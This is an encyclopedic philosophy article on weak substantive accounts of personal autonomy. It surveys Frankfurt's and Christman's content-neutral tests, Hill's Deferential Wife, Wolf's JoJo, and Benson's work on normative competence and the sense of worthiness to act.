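# Weak substantive accounts of autonomy: self-worth, self-trust and normative competence

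## Autonomy, content-neutral theories and the cases that trouble them

In moral and political philosophy, autonomy means governing oneself by acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and the Greeks applied it to city-states that ran their own affairs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, it became a common description of persons only during the European Enlightenment, above all through Immanuel Kant, who held that an autonomous will gives itself the moral law. Most recent philosophical work on autonomy instead concerns personal autonomy, which a person can have or lack in any part of life, from the choice of a career to a smoking habit, and which on most accounts is compatible with choosing badly.

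Weak substantive accounts of personal autonomy hold that, whatever a person wants, she governs herself only if she has certain attitudes toward herself, such as trust in her own judgment or a sense that she is fit to answer for what she does. Philosophers have developed these accounts since the late 1980s, largely in feminist debates about women who willingly accept subordinate lives and in reply to theories that do not require such attitudes.

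Autonomy is not quite the same as freedom of action. A locked door limits what a person can do without changing what she wants, whereas hypnosis, as Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History*, makes a person prefer to do something without stopping her from doing anything. A theory of autonomy therefore has to say what makes a desire a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual answers into two groups. Competency conditions cover the abilities a person needs to govern anything at all, such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions cover the link between a person and her desires, which is the main concern of the two most influential tests in the debate, Harry Frankfurt's and John Christman's.

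### Two tests: endorsement and personal history

Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A craving for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and a wish to be rid of the craving is a second-order desire. When a second-order desire is about which first-order desire should lead to action, Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition. The essay's unwilling addict takes the drug and in one sense wants it, but he wants a different desire to move him to act. He can therefore say, without contradiction, that the force that moves him to take the drug is not his own.

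Frankfurt wrote about free will, but later writers adopted his structure as an account of autonomy, on which a person acts autonomously on a desire if she wants that desire to move her to act. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, gives the example of someone who wants to eat cake. She is autonomous in that desire if she also wants to want cake, but not if she wishes she didn't want it.

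One worry is that the second-order desire may represent the person no better than the first. If it needs endorsement too, the endorsements never stop. In Frankfurt's later articles, as the philosopher Scanlon observes, having the will one wants becomes a matter of identifying wholeheartedly with some of one's higher-order attitudes rather than others. That may halt the regress, but it sets no condition on where the attitudes came from. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Natalie Stoljar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard counterexample, in which a hypnotist implants both the desire and its endorsement, so the victim still counts as autonomous. Gerald Dworkin, who held a view close to Frankfurt's, handled such cases by also requiring "procedural independence", which rules out brainwashing, coercive threats and similar influences.

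Christman changed the test to one about how a desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993), a reply to Christman, quotes his three conditions in full. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to that development, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

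Christman's condition is hypothetical. Few people ever trace where their wants came from, and he requires only that doing so would not have led them to resist. The rationality condition is also undemanding. A person's beliefs must contain no manifest inconsistency, but they need not be true. Christman considered a stricter version, on which there must be objectively good reasons for the desire, and rejected it because it would separate autonomy from the decisions and judgments that real people make.

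In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman replaced "would not have resisted" with "would not be alienated". *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) reproduces the new conditions. The person must be able to form effective intentions and to reflect critically on her basic commitments. If she reflected on a commitment repeatedly and in light of its history, she must not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her own life. Nothing may distort the reflection. Alienation in this sense is strong, since it means that a person feels constrained by a trait and decidedly wants to repudiate it. Christman preferred this condition to Frankfurt's identification because people have many traits that are their own even though they do not wholeheartedly endorse them. Quante replies that the new condition shifts between mild and deep alienation. If only deep alienation counts, the test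 is very easy to pass, and if mild alienation counts too, it is as demanding as the one it replaced.

### Why many philosophers want neutrality

Both tests concern how a person relates to her desires and place no limits on what she desires. Philosophers call such theories procedural or content-neutral and have defended their neutrality on several grounds.

One reason to favour content-neutral theories is respect for different ways of life. Many feminists at first distrusted the idea of autonomy because it seemed to hold up the self-made man as a model and to count against anyone whose life centred on caring for others. On a content-neutral theory, a preference for family life, for dependence on other people or for the religion of one's birth can be as autonomous as a preference for independence. Diana Meyers, whose own theory treats autonomy as a set of skills, objected to theories that "homogenize"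 the people they describe.

Neutrality also keeps self-rule distinct from right rule. A person can govern herself badly, just as a country can. If only good preferences could be autonomous, we could not say that a friend's choice was both a mistake and her own. Christman argues in a similar spirit that, for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine someone in a strange enough situation who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way. For her, the process is an unconventional means of governing herself.

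The worry about paternalism is the most practical of these grounds. Autonomy protects people from interference, and others tend to decide for those who lack it, such as young children. Calling a grown woman's choice non-autonomous therefore weakens her claim to be left alone. Uma Narayan wrote about women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public, and warned against treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". They know that seclusion limits their schooling and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also name benefits, including a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women.

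The weight of these reasons depends partly on what one uses the concept of autonomy for. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, notes that proceduralists tend to connect autonomy with goods such as respect and freedom from coercion, and so prefer theories that count more people as autonomous. Marilyn Friedman argues this way. Other philosophers use the concept to criticise social arrangements, and a more inclusive theory serves them poorly because it may hide the damage they want to find. Martin adds that judging someone's autonomy to be diminished need not justify disrespecting or excluding them.

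### The Deferential Wife

The case that has done most to test neutrality comes from *Servility and self-respect* (Hill 1991, first published in 1973), an essay that was not about autonomy. Hill asks why there seems to be something morally wrong with a submissive housewife if she sacrifices only her own interests. Hill's Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She moves to a new city so that he can have a more attractive job, and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. He does not defer to her about other things in return. She seldom develops values or goals of her own, and she ranks the few she has below his. Hill's diagnosis was moral, and *Self-respect reconsidered* later describes people like her as failing to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they do not know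 they have them or because they value them too little.

Philosophers of autonomy later asked a different question about her, whether she governs herself. Frankfurt's test is whether the desire that moves her is the one she wants to move her. When she packs for the new city, she acts on a first-order desire to do what suits her husband, which competes with her desire to stay near her friends. She has no doubt that she wants the first desire to win, because she wants to be a wife whose husband's wishes settle such things. Unlike the unwilling addict, she gets the will she wants. She is also wholehearted. Andrea Westlund, whose discussion made the case central to this debate, remarks that Hill's character seems "so unambivalent about her subservient role".

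Christman's 1991 test takes her upbringing into account. Suppose that her mother deferred to her father, her church praised wives who did so, and everyone she admired took such deference for granted. The first condition concerns whether she resisted the development of her deference, or would have resisted if she had attended to it. If she were shown this history, she might well say that her parents raised her properly. Paul Benson argued against Christman in the same year that the more deeply a person has absorbed a norm, the less likely they are to object to how they acquired it.

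She is most likely to fail the second condition, that nothing inhibited her reflection. Christman's own example of a woman who lacks autonomy is someone denied all education and punished for showing curiosity about other ways of living. But Hill's description does not require such a past. The wife may have gone to a good school, read widely and met women who live differently. The third condition requires minimal rationality and no self-deception, but it does not require true beliefs. She believes, falsely, that a wife's interests count for less, and she acts consistently with that belief.

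The 2009 version of Christman's account gives much the same result. Hill's deferential wife forms intentions and carries them out, and deference is central to her life story rather than alien to it. A defender of Christman could still cite Hill's remark that she tends not to form values of her own, and argue that she lacks the general capacity to reflect critically. That is a fair reading of some women who fit the description, but not of a woman who has used that capacity to conclude that she should defer.

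So both tests may count her as autonomous, and philosophers differ over whether that is a fault in the tests. Susan Babbitt thinks habitual servility has left her without the kind of self to which the concept of autonomy applies. Under Friedman's theory, a woman whose subservience reflects her deepest commitments would be autonomous, though less so than women who reject such norms altogether. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, treats her case as a version of the older puzzle of the willing slave, and asks how a concept of choice can explain "the choice not to choose".

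### Three kinds of theory

The responses to her fall into three groups, and the difference between them lies in where, if anywhere, a theory puts values.

On a content-neutral theory of autonomy, any preference can be autonomous if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way. On such a theory, a woman who has reflected freely and wants to obey her husband is autonomous in obeying him.

Under a strong substantive theory, the content of some preferences prevents them from being autonomous. On such a theory, a wish to be subservient cannot be autonomous, however carefully the person arrived at it.

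A weak substantive theory builds values into autonomy without directly restricting what a person may prefer. On such a theory, a woman may autonomously choose to keep house for her husband, provided that she respects herself and does not think her judgment worthless. Walsh distinguishes strong theories, which limit the choices of autonomous agents, from weak ones, which limit their character or attitude. The weak substantive view owes much to Benson's cases of gaslighting, in which people come to doubt their own minds. Since about 2000, critics have questioned whether it can remain distinct from both content-neutral and strong substantive theories.

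The line between content-neutral and weakly substantive theories is not always sharp. Meyers defends neutrality about life plans but holds that nobody can exercise the skills of autonomy without self-respect, so some readers class the theory as weakly substantive. Feminists also disagree about whether a theory of autonomy should have normative content. *Feminist Intuitions and the Normative Substance of Autonomy* (Benson 2005) describes two camps. Some feminists think only a theory with normative content can explain how oppressive upbringing damages autonomy. Others find such theories intolerably restrictive, because self-directing people must be free to adopt values that the theory does not prescribe.

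A second distinction, independent of this one, is between causal conditions, which help to bring autonomy about, and constitutive conditions, which are part of what autonomy is. Martin's example is equality in relationships. If growing up among equals helps people learn to reflect on their desires and act on them, equality is a causal condition, and someone who picked up the same skills in a rigid hierarchy would be no less autonomous. If equality is part of the definition of autonomy, nobody in an unequal relationship is autonomous with respect to it, whatever her skills. Christman calls the claim that equality is part of the definition "dangerous", since it settles the Deferential Wife's case in advance. Most content-neutral theorists accept only causal claims about social conditions, though Westlund's content-neutral theory makes a relation to other people part of the definition.

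The same distinction applies to a person's attitudes toward herself. Friedman grants that good relationships can supply self-trust and self-confidence, and that these strengthen the capacity for reflection on which autonomy depends. This is a causal claim, and a content-neutral theorist can accept it. A weak substantive theorist who requires self-trust makes the stronger claim that a person who lacks it falls short of governing herself even if her capacity for reflection is fully intact.

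## Normative competence: Benson and Wolf, 1987 to 1991

The Deferential Wife endorses her deference, yet many philosophers doubt that she governs herself. In the late 1980s Susan Wolf and Paul Benson, writing about responsibility and freedom rather than about her, each proposed a condition that could explain this doubt. Because a person may endorse what she wants and still be unable to see what counts against it, they also required the ability to recognise and appreciate the standards that apply to one's conduct and to use them in choosing. Later writers call this ability normative competence.

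Gary Watson had already proposed a smaller repair. He argued that doing what one has endorsed is not enough, and tied a person's own actions to her values instead of to her desires about desires. But upbringing shapes values as well. Stoljar observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that someone who has absorbed an oppressive norm thoroughly enough will value it and treat it as one of her ends, so Watson's version does not remove the doubt.

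### JoJo

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) treated Frankfurt's and Watson's theories as versions of a single "deep self view". On that view, a person is responsible for an action if her will governs it and her deep self (her higher-order desires or values) governs her will.

Wolf's counterexample is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator called Jo the First. The father gives the boy a special education and lets him watch the daily work of ruling. JoJo comes to admire his father and share his values, and as an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he emphatically says yes. He therefore meets both conditions of the deep self view. Wolf still thought it "dubious at best" that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood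 could have turned out differently.

Wolf denied that this is because JoJo did not choose his deep self. Nobody creates the self from which they act, so requiring them to do so would excuse everyone, and adding another layer of self that chooses the first only moves the question back. She looked instead for something a person can have without having chosen it, and found it in the M'Naghten rule, the criminal law's test of sanity, which requires that the accused knew what he was doing and knew whether it was right or wrong. JoJo knows what he is doing but, according to Wolf, lacks the ability to know that it is wrong. All of us have values we could not help acquiring, but his prevent him from recognising and appreciating the world for what it is. She extended the diagnosis to slaveowners of the 1850s, Nazis of the 1930s and many male chauvinists of her father's generation, to whom, she wrote,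 we assign less than full responsibility.

Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, doubted that most people share this reaction. Their own students had needed a good deal of coaching to reach it. They gave each of ninety students one of three versions of the story and asked how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.8 when the story left out his childhood and 4.77 when he grew up at his father's side in a country cut off from the outside world. The third version added a year abroad at 21 to this upbringing, during which he saw rulers who treated their subjects with respect. Its average was 4.93, not significantly different from 4.77.

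A terrible upbringing thus lowered blame but came nowhere near removing it. That counts against Wolf's verdict on JoJo, though it fits her milder remark about slaveowners and chauvinists. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected blame to rise in the third version, where JoJo had seen an alternative, but the answers showed no such rise. Perhaps the students thought that he could not have learned from a year among decent rulers, as Wolf claims. Faraci and Shoemaker reply that exposure alone may not dispel ignorance this deep, and that thirty answers to each version may be too few to reveal a difference.

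Their other objection does not depend on the survey. Wolf's argument requires that JoJo be unable to know that cruelty is wrong, but the story establishes only that he does not know it.

### Benson's definition

Benson came to a similar condition through the problem of free will. According to the abstract on his PhilPeople page, his 1984 Princeton dissertation argued that the ability to do otherwise cannot distinguish free action from other intentional action, because anyone who acts intentionally has it. He proposed looking instead at people's ability to criticise possible courses of action by the standards that apply to them. He developed the idea in "Freedom and Value" (1987) and gave it a feminist form in "Feminist Second Thoughts about Free Agency" (1990).

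The 1990 essay defines normative competence as the abilities to be aware of the standards that apply to one's actions, to appreciate them, and to use them well when evaluating one's options. These abilities can fail separately. A man at a funeral in an unfamiliar country may not know that the mourners expect silence. He may know the rule from a guidebook but not see why it matters to them. Or he may understand it but be too agitated to think of it when his phone rings. Benson cared about these abilities because he thought that free actions reveal who we are, to ourselves and to others, when others might assess what we do. If the man answers the phone out of ignorance, the mourners learn little about whether he respects them.

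Benson called normative competence relational in three respects. It is directed toward other people, because it reveals certain features of the agent to them. Its content depends on the particular standards by which her freedom is assessed, so someone may be competent in one area of life and not in another. And those standards express the point of view of people and institutions to whom she has concrete ties, such as friends, family, colleagues and neighbours. This last point separates him from Wolf, who holds that responsible agents must be able to grasp objective moral reasons.

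Benson used this to explain why agency can be so difficult for women in a sexist society. If many of the norms around a woman belittle her contributions and deny her dignity, then becoming competent in them means learning to judge herself by them, and free agency appears to her "as a self-destructive goal". He thought women could escape this by developing other norms together, through activities such as consciousness-raising.

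In 1990 Benson wrote about "free agency" rather than autonomy. Stoljar treats his proposal as an account of autonomy because the capacity for free agency is also a capacity for agency that is one's own. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, notes that Benson and Wolf wrote about freedom, although philosophers of autonomy often cite them as models. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, explains that Wolf, in her 1990 book *Freedom Within Reason*, uses "autonomy" for a power to rise above one's heredity and upbringing and be the ultimate source of one's values. Wolf thinks that nobody could have a reason to want to exercise this power and that responsibility doesn't depend on it. In her view, responsibility requires only the ability to act in accordance with Reason, her name for the faculties that help people form true beliefs and good values. Philosophers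 who present JoJo as a failure of autonomy are therefore adapting an argument that Wolf made about responsibility.

### The student and "the right look"

Benson wrote explicitly about autonomy in "Autonomy and Oppressive Socialization" (1991), which contains his objection to Christman. It describes an eighteen-year-old college student who excels in her work, has many friends and leads an active and challenging life. She also regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look", and she spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body shape. She is not subservient to anyone and has plenty of goals of her own, so a critic cannot explain her case by saying that she has hardly formed a point of view, as one might with the Deferential Wife.

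Christman asks whether the student would have resisted the development of her desire if she had attended to it. Suppose a friend reminds her of the magazines she read at twelve, the compliments she got when she had taken trouble over her looks, and the remarks when she had not. Someone who already doubted that looks measure a person's worth might be angry to discover how she came to believe it. The student has no such doubt, so she would see this history as the way she learned something important, much as she learned to spell. Benson objects that she would not have resisted even with full knowledge of the process, and so she passes Christman's test.

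A defender of Christman could answer that beauty norms inhibit her reflection and so violate his second condition. But she does reflect on her appearance, often and in detail, using the standard those norms supply. To call this inhibition, the defender would have to say what is wrong with the standard, which a content-neutral theorist hopes to avoid.

A theorist of normative competence can attribute the problem to the student's inability to appreciate the good reasons not to measure her worth by her looks. This inability concerns only one subject, so the theorist need not suggest that she is foolish or that her choices of courses and friends are not her own.

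### Competent people who choose badly

These conditions do not restrict what a person may want. Benson wrote in 2005 that a competent person may still act wrongly or have bad values, since competence falls "some distance short of perfect evaluative perception". Wolf's 1990 book gives the everyday example of Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers. As Russell reports the case, Rose can recognise what she ought to do and nothing prevents her from doing it, so others may fairly blame her. Wolf contrasts her with Tony, a counterpart of JoJo, whose upbringing has left him psychologically unable to do what is right.

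The same reasoning applies to subservience. A woman may understand the case for equal standing in a marriage, feel its force and still decide to defer to her husband. On a competence account, her decision can be free even if others find it regrettable.

Knutzen uses Adam and Eve as an example. One theorist might hold that they are autonomous only as long as they don't eat the fruit of a certain tree. Another might require them to be able to appreciate the reasons that bear on their choices, whatever they decide to eat. Knutzen calls the ban on the fruit a direct constraint and the required ability an indirect one. He prefers these labels to "strong" and "weak" because it is not obvious which theorist asks more of Adam and Eve.

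In practice, the indirect constraint easily turns into the direct one. A person who cannot see what is wrong with a choice and a person who can see it but chooses badly may do the same thing and defend it in similar words. An observer who finds the choice plainly bad will be tempted to treat it as proof of incompetence. Faraci and Shoemaker found this gap between ignorance and inability in Wolf's argument. Without evidence of inability apart from the choice itself, a competence theorist ends up disqualifying people for what they want.

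Defining autonomy as an ability also raises a question about its value. We usually think autonomy is worth promoting, but an ability that someone never uses well seems to be worth little. If autonomy instead required using the ability well, only the virtuous would be autonomous, and there would be no autonomous bad choices for others to respect. Knutzen offers two answers. The ability may be valuable because it gives a person the chance to live a life for which she is responsible. Or our thinking about autonomy may contain two ideals, being a responsible chooser and choosing well. Knutzen finds some truth in both answers and thinks a theory that combines the two ideals is worth exploring, though he does not work one out.

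### Whose standards count

By the standards of many people around her, the student is competent. She knows what the right look is, cares about it, and judges herself by it with some skill. Benson said that the relevant standards come from people and institutions with whom the agent has concrete ties. If her friends and family all share the prevailing view of beauty, she has every ability that his definition requires. Stoljar makes this objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguing that judging the student incompetent requires some other normative standpoint and that it is unclear where Benson could get it.

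Benson might reply that the people around the student do not all judge her by her looks. Her teachers admire her work and her friends like her company, and by their standards her worth has little to do with her hair. Perhaps, then, she fails to apply standards she already knows. This may well be true of many such students, but it helps Benson only if the student ought to judge herself by her teachers' standards. Her ties to her teachers are no more concrete than her ties to the people who comment on her clothes, so Benson needs some other reason to rank the teachers' standards higher. Consciousness-raising does not provide one. A group may teach her to see herself differently, but until she joins, she is competent by the only standards she has.

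Wolf avoids this problem because her standards are objective, but Faraci and Shoemaker object that her view requires moral facts that sane people can recognise much as they recognise facts about physical objects. Many philosophers reject such facts, including those who think moral truths arise from what reasonable people would agree to.

Stoljar made a similar choice in her own theory, arguing in a 2000 essay that normative competence requires true beliefs as well as critical reflection. Her cases came from Kristin Luker's book *Taking Chances*, a study of women who had access to contraception, took risks with it and later had abortions. Luker thought that the women had weighed the pros and cons rationally. Stoljar pointed to the norms behind their reasoning, for instance that pregnancy makes a woman worthier or that a decent woman does not plan for sex. She concluded that the women had internalised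 false norms and so could not see that they were false.

Elizabeth Sperry replied in 2013 that many of them may have internalised nothing of the kind. In the 1960s, a woman who wanted to marry for economic reasons might have known that men would regard her as a "real woman" only if she proved fertile. She could have taken account of this attitude without sharing it. One of Luker's interviewees said she had stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility spoiled her enjoyment of sex. Sperry's point shows how easily a theorist can attribute incompetence to people who are dealing shrewdly with other people's prejudices, though it does not refute the idea of normative competence.

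Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, raises a different problem for Stoljar. Diana Meyers describes an unregenerate "macho male" who beats his wife to remind her of her place and respects himself for doing so. Like the women in Luker's study, he has absorbed a false norm without questioning it, so under Stoljar's theory he is no more autonomous than they are. Lee finds this implausible because he has more power and more room to act otherwise. A woman who plans for contraception may be thought promiscuous, and her chances of marriage may suffer. A man who stops hitting his wife risks little more than a reputation for being soft. Lee concludes that he is more autonomous and also more liable to blame.

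Lee gives good reason to think that normative competence is not the whole of autonomy, but it may still be part of it. A defender of Stoljar could agree that the macho male has more options than the women and still hold that they are all equally blind to the falsity of their norms. Much of the difference Lee describes is in the options each of them has, while the dispute over endorsement was about whether a desire is the person's own. Benson's 1990 definition also treats the macho male and the women alike, but with the opposite result, since both may be perfectly competent by the norms of their own surroundings.

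### Autonomy and responsibility

Critics also suspect that competence theorists have confused autonomy with moral responsibility. JoJo's upbringing may excuse him from full blame, but Stoljar thinks it may be too quick to conclude that his acts do not come from his own agency, since they express values he holds without reservation. Benson took this worry seriously and revised his account in 1994 to keep the two concepts apart.

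Knutzen draws the opposite lesson and treats the link with responsibility as a reason to return to normative competence. He holds that autonomy entails responsibility, though a person can be responsible without being fully autonomous. Much of his evidence comes from the ethics of paternalism. We interfere with children more readily than with adults, and we think stopping a man from crossing an unsafe bridge is easier to justify if he does not know it is unsafe. In both comparisons, the person with the weaker claim to be left alone is also less responsible.

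Knutzen next uses Watson's distinction between two senses of responsibility. An action is attributable to someone if it shows what she is like and what she cares about. She is accountable for it if she had the kind of control that makes it fair to hold her to account for it. Knutzen grants that content-neutral theories explain attributability, since they are designed to pick out the desires that are really a person's own, but he doubts that they can explain accountability. An agent who cannot grasp what makes one choice better than another is like someone throwing darts blindfolded, and it would be odd to think less of her for missing. Knutzen also imagines a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. He suggests that we would have more reason not to interfere if she were sensitive to what matters in the choice than if she merely had a settled outlook of her own.

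Knutzen offers a further argument, about ignorance. Someone who smokes without knowing that it harms her health is less autonomous in smoking than someone who knows. A smoker who knows the medical facts but has no idea what is good for her, or why illness would be a reason to stop, seems just as ignorant. A theorist who thinks that ignorance of facts diminishes autonomy therefore needs to explain why ignorance of values does not.

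Michael McKenna avoids the demand by denying that even factual ignorance undermines autonomy. His character Tal gives a sick friend poison from a mislabelled bottle, and McKenna counts the act as autonomous because Tal follows his own principle of attempting to help those who suffer. Knutzen replies that this verdict depends on the word "attempting". Tal cares about his friend getting better, and he has no control over that if the label is wrong.

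These arguments are persuasive about people who are entirely blind to values, but the student grasps most of what matters in her life and goes wrong about one thing. Whether Knutzen would count her as autonomous depends on how much competence autonomy requires, and he has a reason not to require much. Christman had warned that if autonomy rests on competence, people's protection from interference will vary with how competent they are. Knutzen replies that everyone above a certain threshold can have the same rights, that the threshold need not be particularly high, and that the state may be obliged not to look too closely at differences above it. This keeps the account within ordinary liberal practice, but the student surely clears a modest threshold, and the Deferential Wife probably does too.

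Knutzen allows that people above the threshold can be autonomous to different degrees, so he could describe the student as autonomous but less so about her looks. Friedman, a content-neutral theorist, already says something similar about women whose deepest commitments are subservient. This description also raises the question that Benson left open in 1990, because calling the student's competence reduced requires deciding which standards she ought to have noticed.

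## Self-worth: Benson's cases of induced self-doubt, 1994 to 2000

Until 1991 Benson wrote about people who cannot see which standards matter. In "Free Agency and Self-Worth" (1994) he turned to people who can see this but have come to believe that they can't. Such a person may stop deciding things for herself even though nothing is wrong with her judgment. Benson argued that she is less free as a result, and that content-neutral theories cannot explain why. Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, describes the change as a move from the objective question of whether a person has the relevant abilities to her own sense of whether she has them. Benson's 1994 article, like his earlier essays, is about free agency, but philosophers of autonomy have adopted its examples.

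### Two wives

One example comes from the 1944 film *Gaslight*. Daventry, in *Seeing Oneself as a Source of Reasons*, relays the philosopher Kate Abramson's summary of the plot. Gregory wants to have his wife Paula hospitalized as mentally unstable so that he can get her jewels. He secretly takes a brooch from her purse to make her doubt her clear memory of putting it there. He also slips his watch into the purse, accuses her of stealing it, and pretends to find it in front of her friends. Paula comes to believe that she is losing her mind. Because she no longer trusts what she notices, she does not work out what Gregory is after.

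In the other example, which Benson invented, a woman is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and sometimes has emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, whom she trusts, is a respected Victorian physician. He mistakes her temperament for a disorder and tells her that she is unstable and "hysterical", a diagnosis that most of his profession would have endorsed. Unlike Gregory, he believes what he says. She becomes helpless and disoriented, loses confidence in her decisions, feels unworthy to act in front of other people and avoids them.

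Benson needs the case of the doctor's wife because content-neutral theories can account for Paula's. If someone showed Paula how the watch got into her purse, she would be furious about how she came to distrust herself. Her wish to avoid company would therefore fail Christman's test. The doctor's wife could review everything her husband did and find nothing to resent, because he observed her, applied the medicine of his day and told her what he concluded.

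### The argument

Benson's argument about the doctor's wife has four premises:

1. She can still reflect, weigh reasons and act on her conclusions.
2. She accepts the process that led her to distrust herself, and she has respectable grounds for accepting it.
3. Content-neutral theories require only sound reflection and acceptance of this kind, so they count her as free.
4. She is not free, or is much less free than she was.

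If all four are true, freedom requires something that content-neutral theories leave out.

Suppose friends invite her to dinner and she decides to stay at home. She would like to see them, but she wants to act on her fear of making a scene, so she has the will she wants and passes Frankfurt's test. For Christman's test, she first has to consider how she came to be afraid. She remembers the outbursts, her husband's worry and the diagnosis, and she does not object to any of it. Benson writes that she reaches her low view of herself "on the basis of reasons that are valued by a scientific establishment", which society respects and she trusts. She also meets Christman's other conditions. Nobody has drugged or hypnotised her, she thinks about her condition a great deal, and it would be odd to call a Victorian woman irrational for believing the doctors.

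The doctor's wife also meets Benson's own condition of normative competence. She knows how guests should behave, understands why it matters to the hosts, and could behave that way if she went. Her case differs from that of the student who measured her worth by "the right look", because the student's problem was the standard she applied to herself. The doctor's wife may hold only the sensible view that people who cannot control themselves should be careful in company, and mistakenly think that she is one of them.

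The fourth premise rests on our reaction to the case, which Benson supports by describing what has happened to the woman. She still acts intentionally and for reasons, but she has become "quite disengaged from her actions". She has no confidence that her conclusions are worth acting on. Her powers of reflection still work, but she no longer identifies with them, much as someone with only one instrument might follow its readings while believing it is broken.

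### The sense of being worthy to act

Benson's explanation is that she has lost the sense of being worthy to act. On page 660 of the article, he defines this sense as thinking of oneself "as being competent to answer for one's conduct". One must feel able to answer the demands that, "from one's point of view, others might appropriately apply" to what one does.

The definition concerns how a person regards herself, not whether she can in fact answer for what she does or whether anyone else thinks she can. If the doctor's wife had dismissed the diagnosis, she would have kept her sense of worthiness, whatever her husband and his colleagues believed. Because she accepts it, she loses that sense even though she is competent.

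A person can answer for her conduct without justifying it. Suppose the doctor's wife does go to the dinner and leaves the table abruptly, and a guest later asks her why. She might say that the conversation had turned cruel, or she might admit that she was rude. A confident woman could give either answer. The doctor's wife could say the same words, but she would suspect that what feels to her like a reason is only a symptom. She does not see herself as someone whose account of her behaviour deserves to be heard.

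The demands are those that others might make, but the person herself judges which of them are appropriate. Seventeenth-century Quakers who refused to take off their hats to magistrates did not meet the magistrates' standard of respect. But they thought the standard illegitimate and were ready to explain why, so they had the sense of worthiness that Benson describes. Benson deliberately left room for such people. He held that not knowing or accepting the norms of one's society, or even withdrawing from most forms of community, need not make a person less free.

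Because Benson leaves this judgment to the agent, he no longer has to say whose standards count, the question that troubled his 1990 account. But this also weakens his explanation of the student. Stoljar points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the student may think the norms of the fashion industry rightly apply to her. If so, she can regard herself as competent to answer for the money she spends on her hair. Wilson finds a similar division among the women in Luker's study of contraceptive risk. Some lacked a sense of worthiness and let others decide for them, or drifted because they did not think themselves capable of deciding. Others endorsed the norm that good women do not plan for sex and thought they had decided well. Benson's condition gives no reason to call this second group unfree.

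Oppression can give a person bad standards, and it can convince her that she is unfit to meet any standards. Benson's 1994 condition, a weak substantive one, covers only the second kind of damage. Under this condition, the Deferential Wife is unfree if she does not regard herself as fit to be what Benson calls the "author of her own conduct", but she meets the condition if she considers herself able to explain why she defers. Wilson describes a man from a racial minority who always defers to members of the majority because he has come to believe that he has less worth and less moral ability than they do. If he deferred only because he feared violence, the threat would be restricting him, and his view of himself might be sound.

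Wilson also objects that the condition is too subjective. A child may feel fully competent to decide to have an arm covered in tattoos, but we would not call the decision autonomous. Benson presented a sense of worthiness as one necessary condition for freedom among others, so he can reply that the child lacks something else, such as the ability to appreciate what a permanent tattoo involves.

### Shame and slavery

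Benson thought that other experiences could damage freedom in the same way. Severe shame may leave a person "wanting to hide, even to disappear", so that no one sees his weakness or inadequacy. It disrupts what he does and confuses his thinking. For example, a teacher might be unable to face his colleagues after they discover that he passed off a published essay as his own. He stops going to meetings and takes long routes through the building to avoid them. He reasons as well as he did the week before, but he cannot picture himself standing in front of these people and accounting for himself.

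Benson's other example is slaves whose treatment had degraded them psychologically, so that they lost respect for their own dignity as persons or never gained it. He asked what they have in common with the doctor's wife and the ashamed person, since the three lack different things. The slaves lack moral self-respect, while the other two would normally keep some of it. The doctor's wife doubts her ability to evaluate herself, whereas the ashamed person is hurt by his own evaluation because he trusts it. According to Benson, all three see themselves as not in a position to meet the standards that they think should govern dealings with other people.

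Wilson thinks the common element is simply a lack of self-respect, and appeals to Robin Dillon's account of three kinds of people without it. The Servile do not appreciate their own moral rights, the Ashamed think they have failed to live up to standards that determine their worth, and the Self-Doubters do not trust their ability to live up to them in future. These closely match Benson's slave, ashamed person and gaslighted woman. But the match depends on a broad notion of self-respect that includes confidence in one's own judgment. Benson uses the term more narrowly when he claims that the ashamed person keeps some moral self-respect, so some of this disagreement is verbal.

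The two proposals differ over a servile person who is articulate and sure of herself. Suppose the Deferential Wife can defend her view that a wife's interests count for less, enjoys the argument and never doubts her competence to conduct it. Wilson's account, which requires her to see her plans and desires as mattering as much as anyone else's, counts her deference as less than autonomous, while Benson's does not. Someone who is certain that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy will prefer Wilson's condition. But Wilson has to say that a person can be wrong about her own importance in a way that removes her autonomy, even if she reasons well and stands by what she does. That is harder to defend against a content-neutral theorist than Benson's claim that someone who thinks she is crazy has lost something she needs in order to act.

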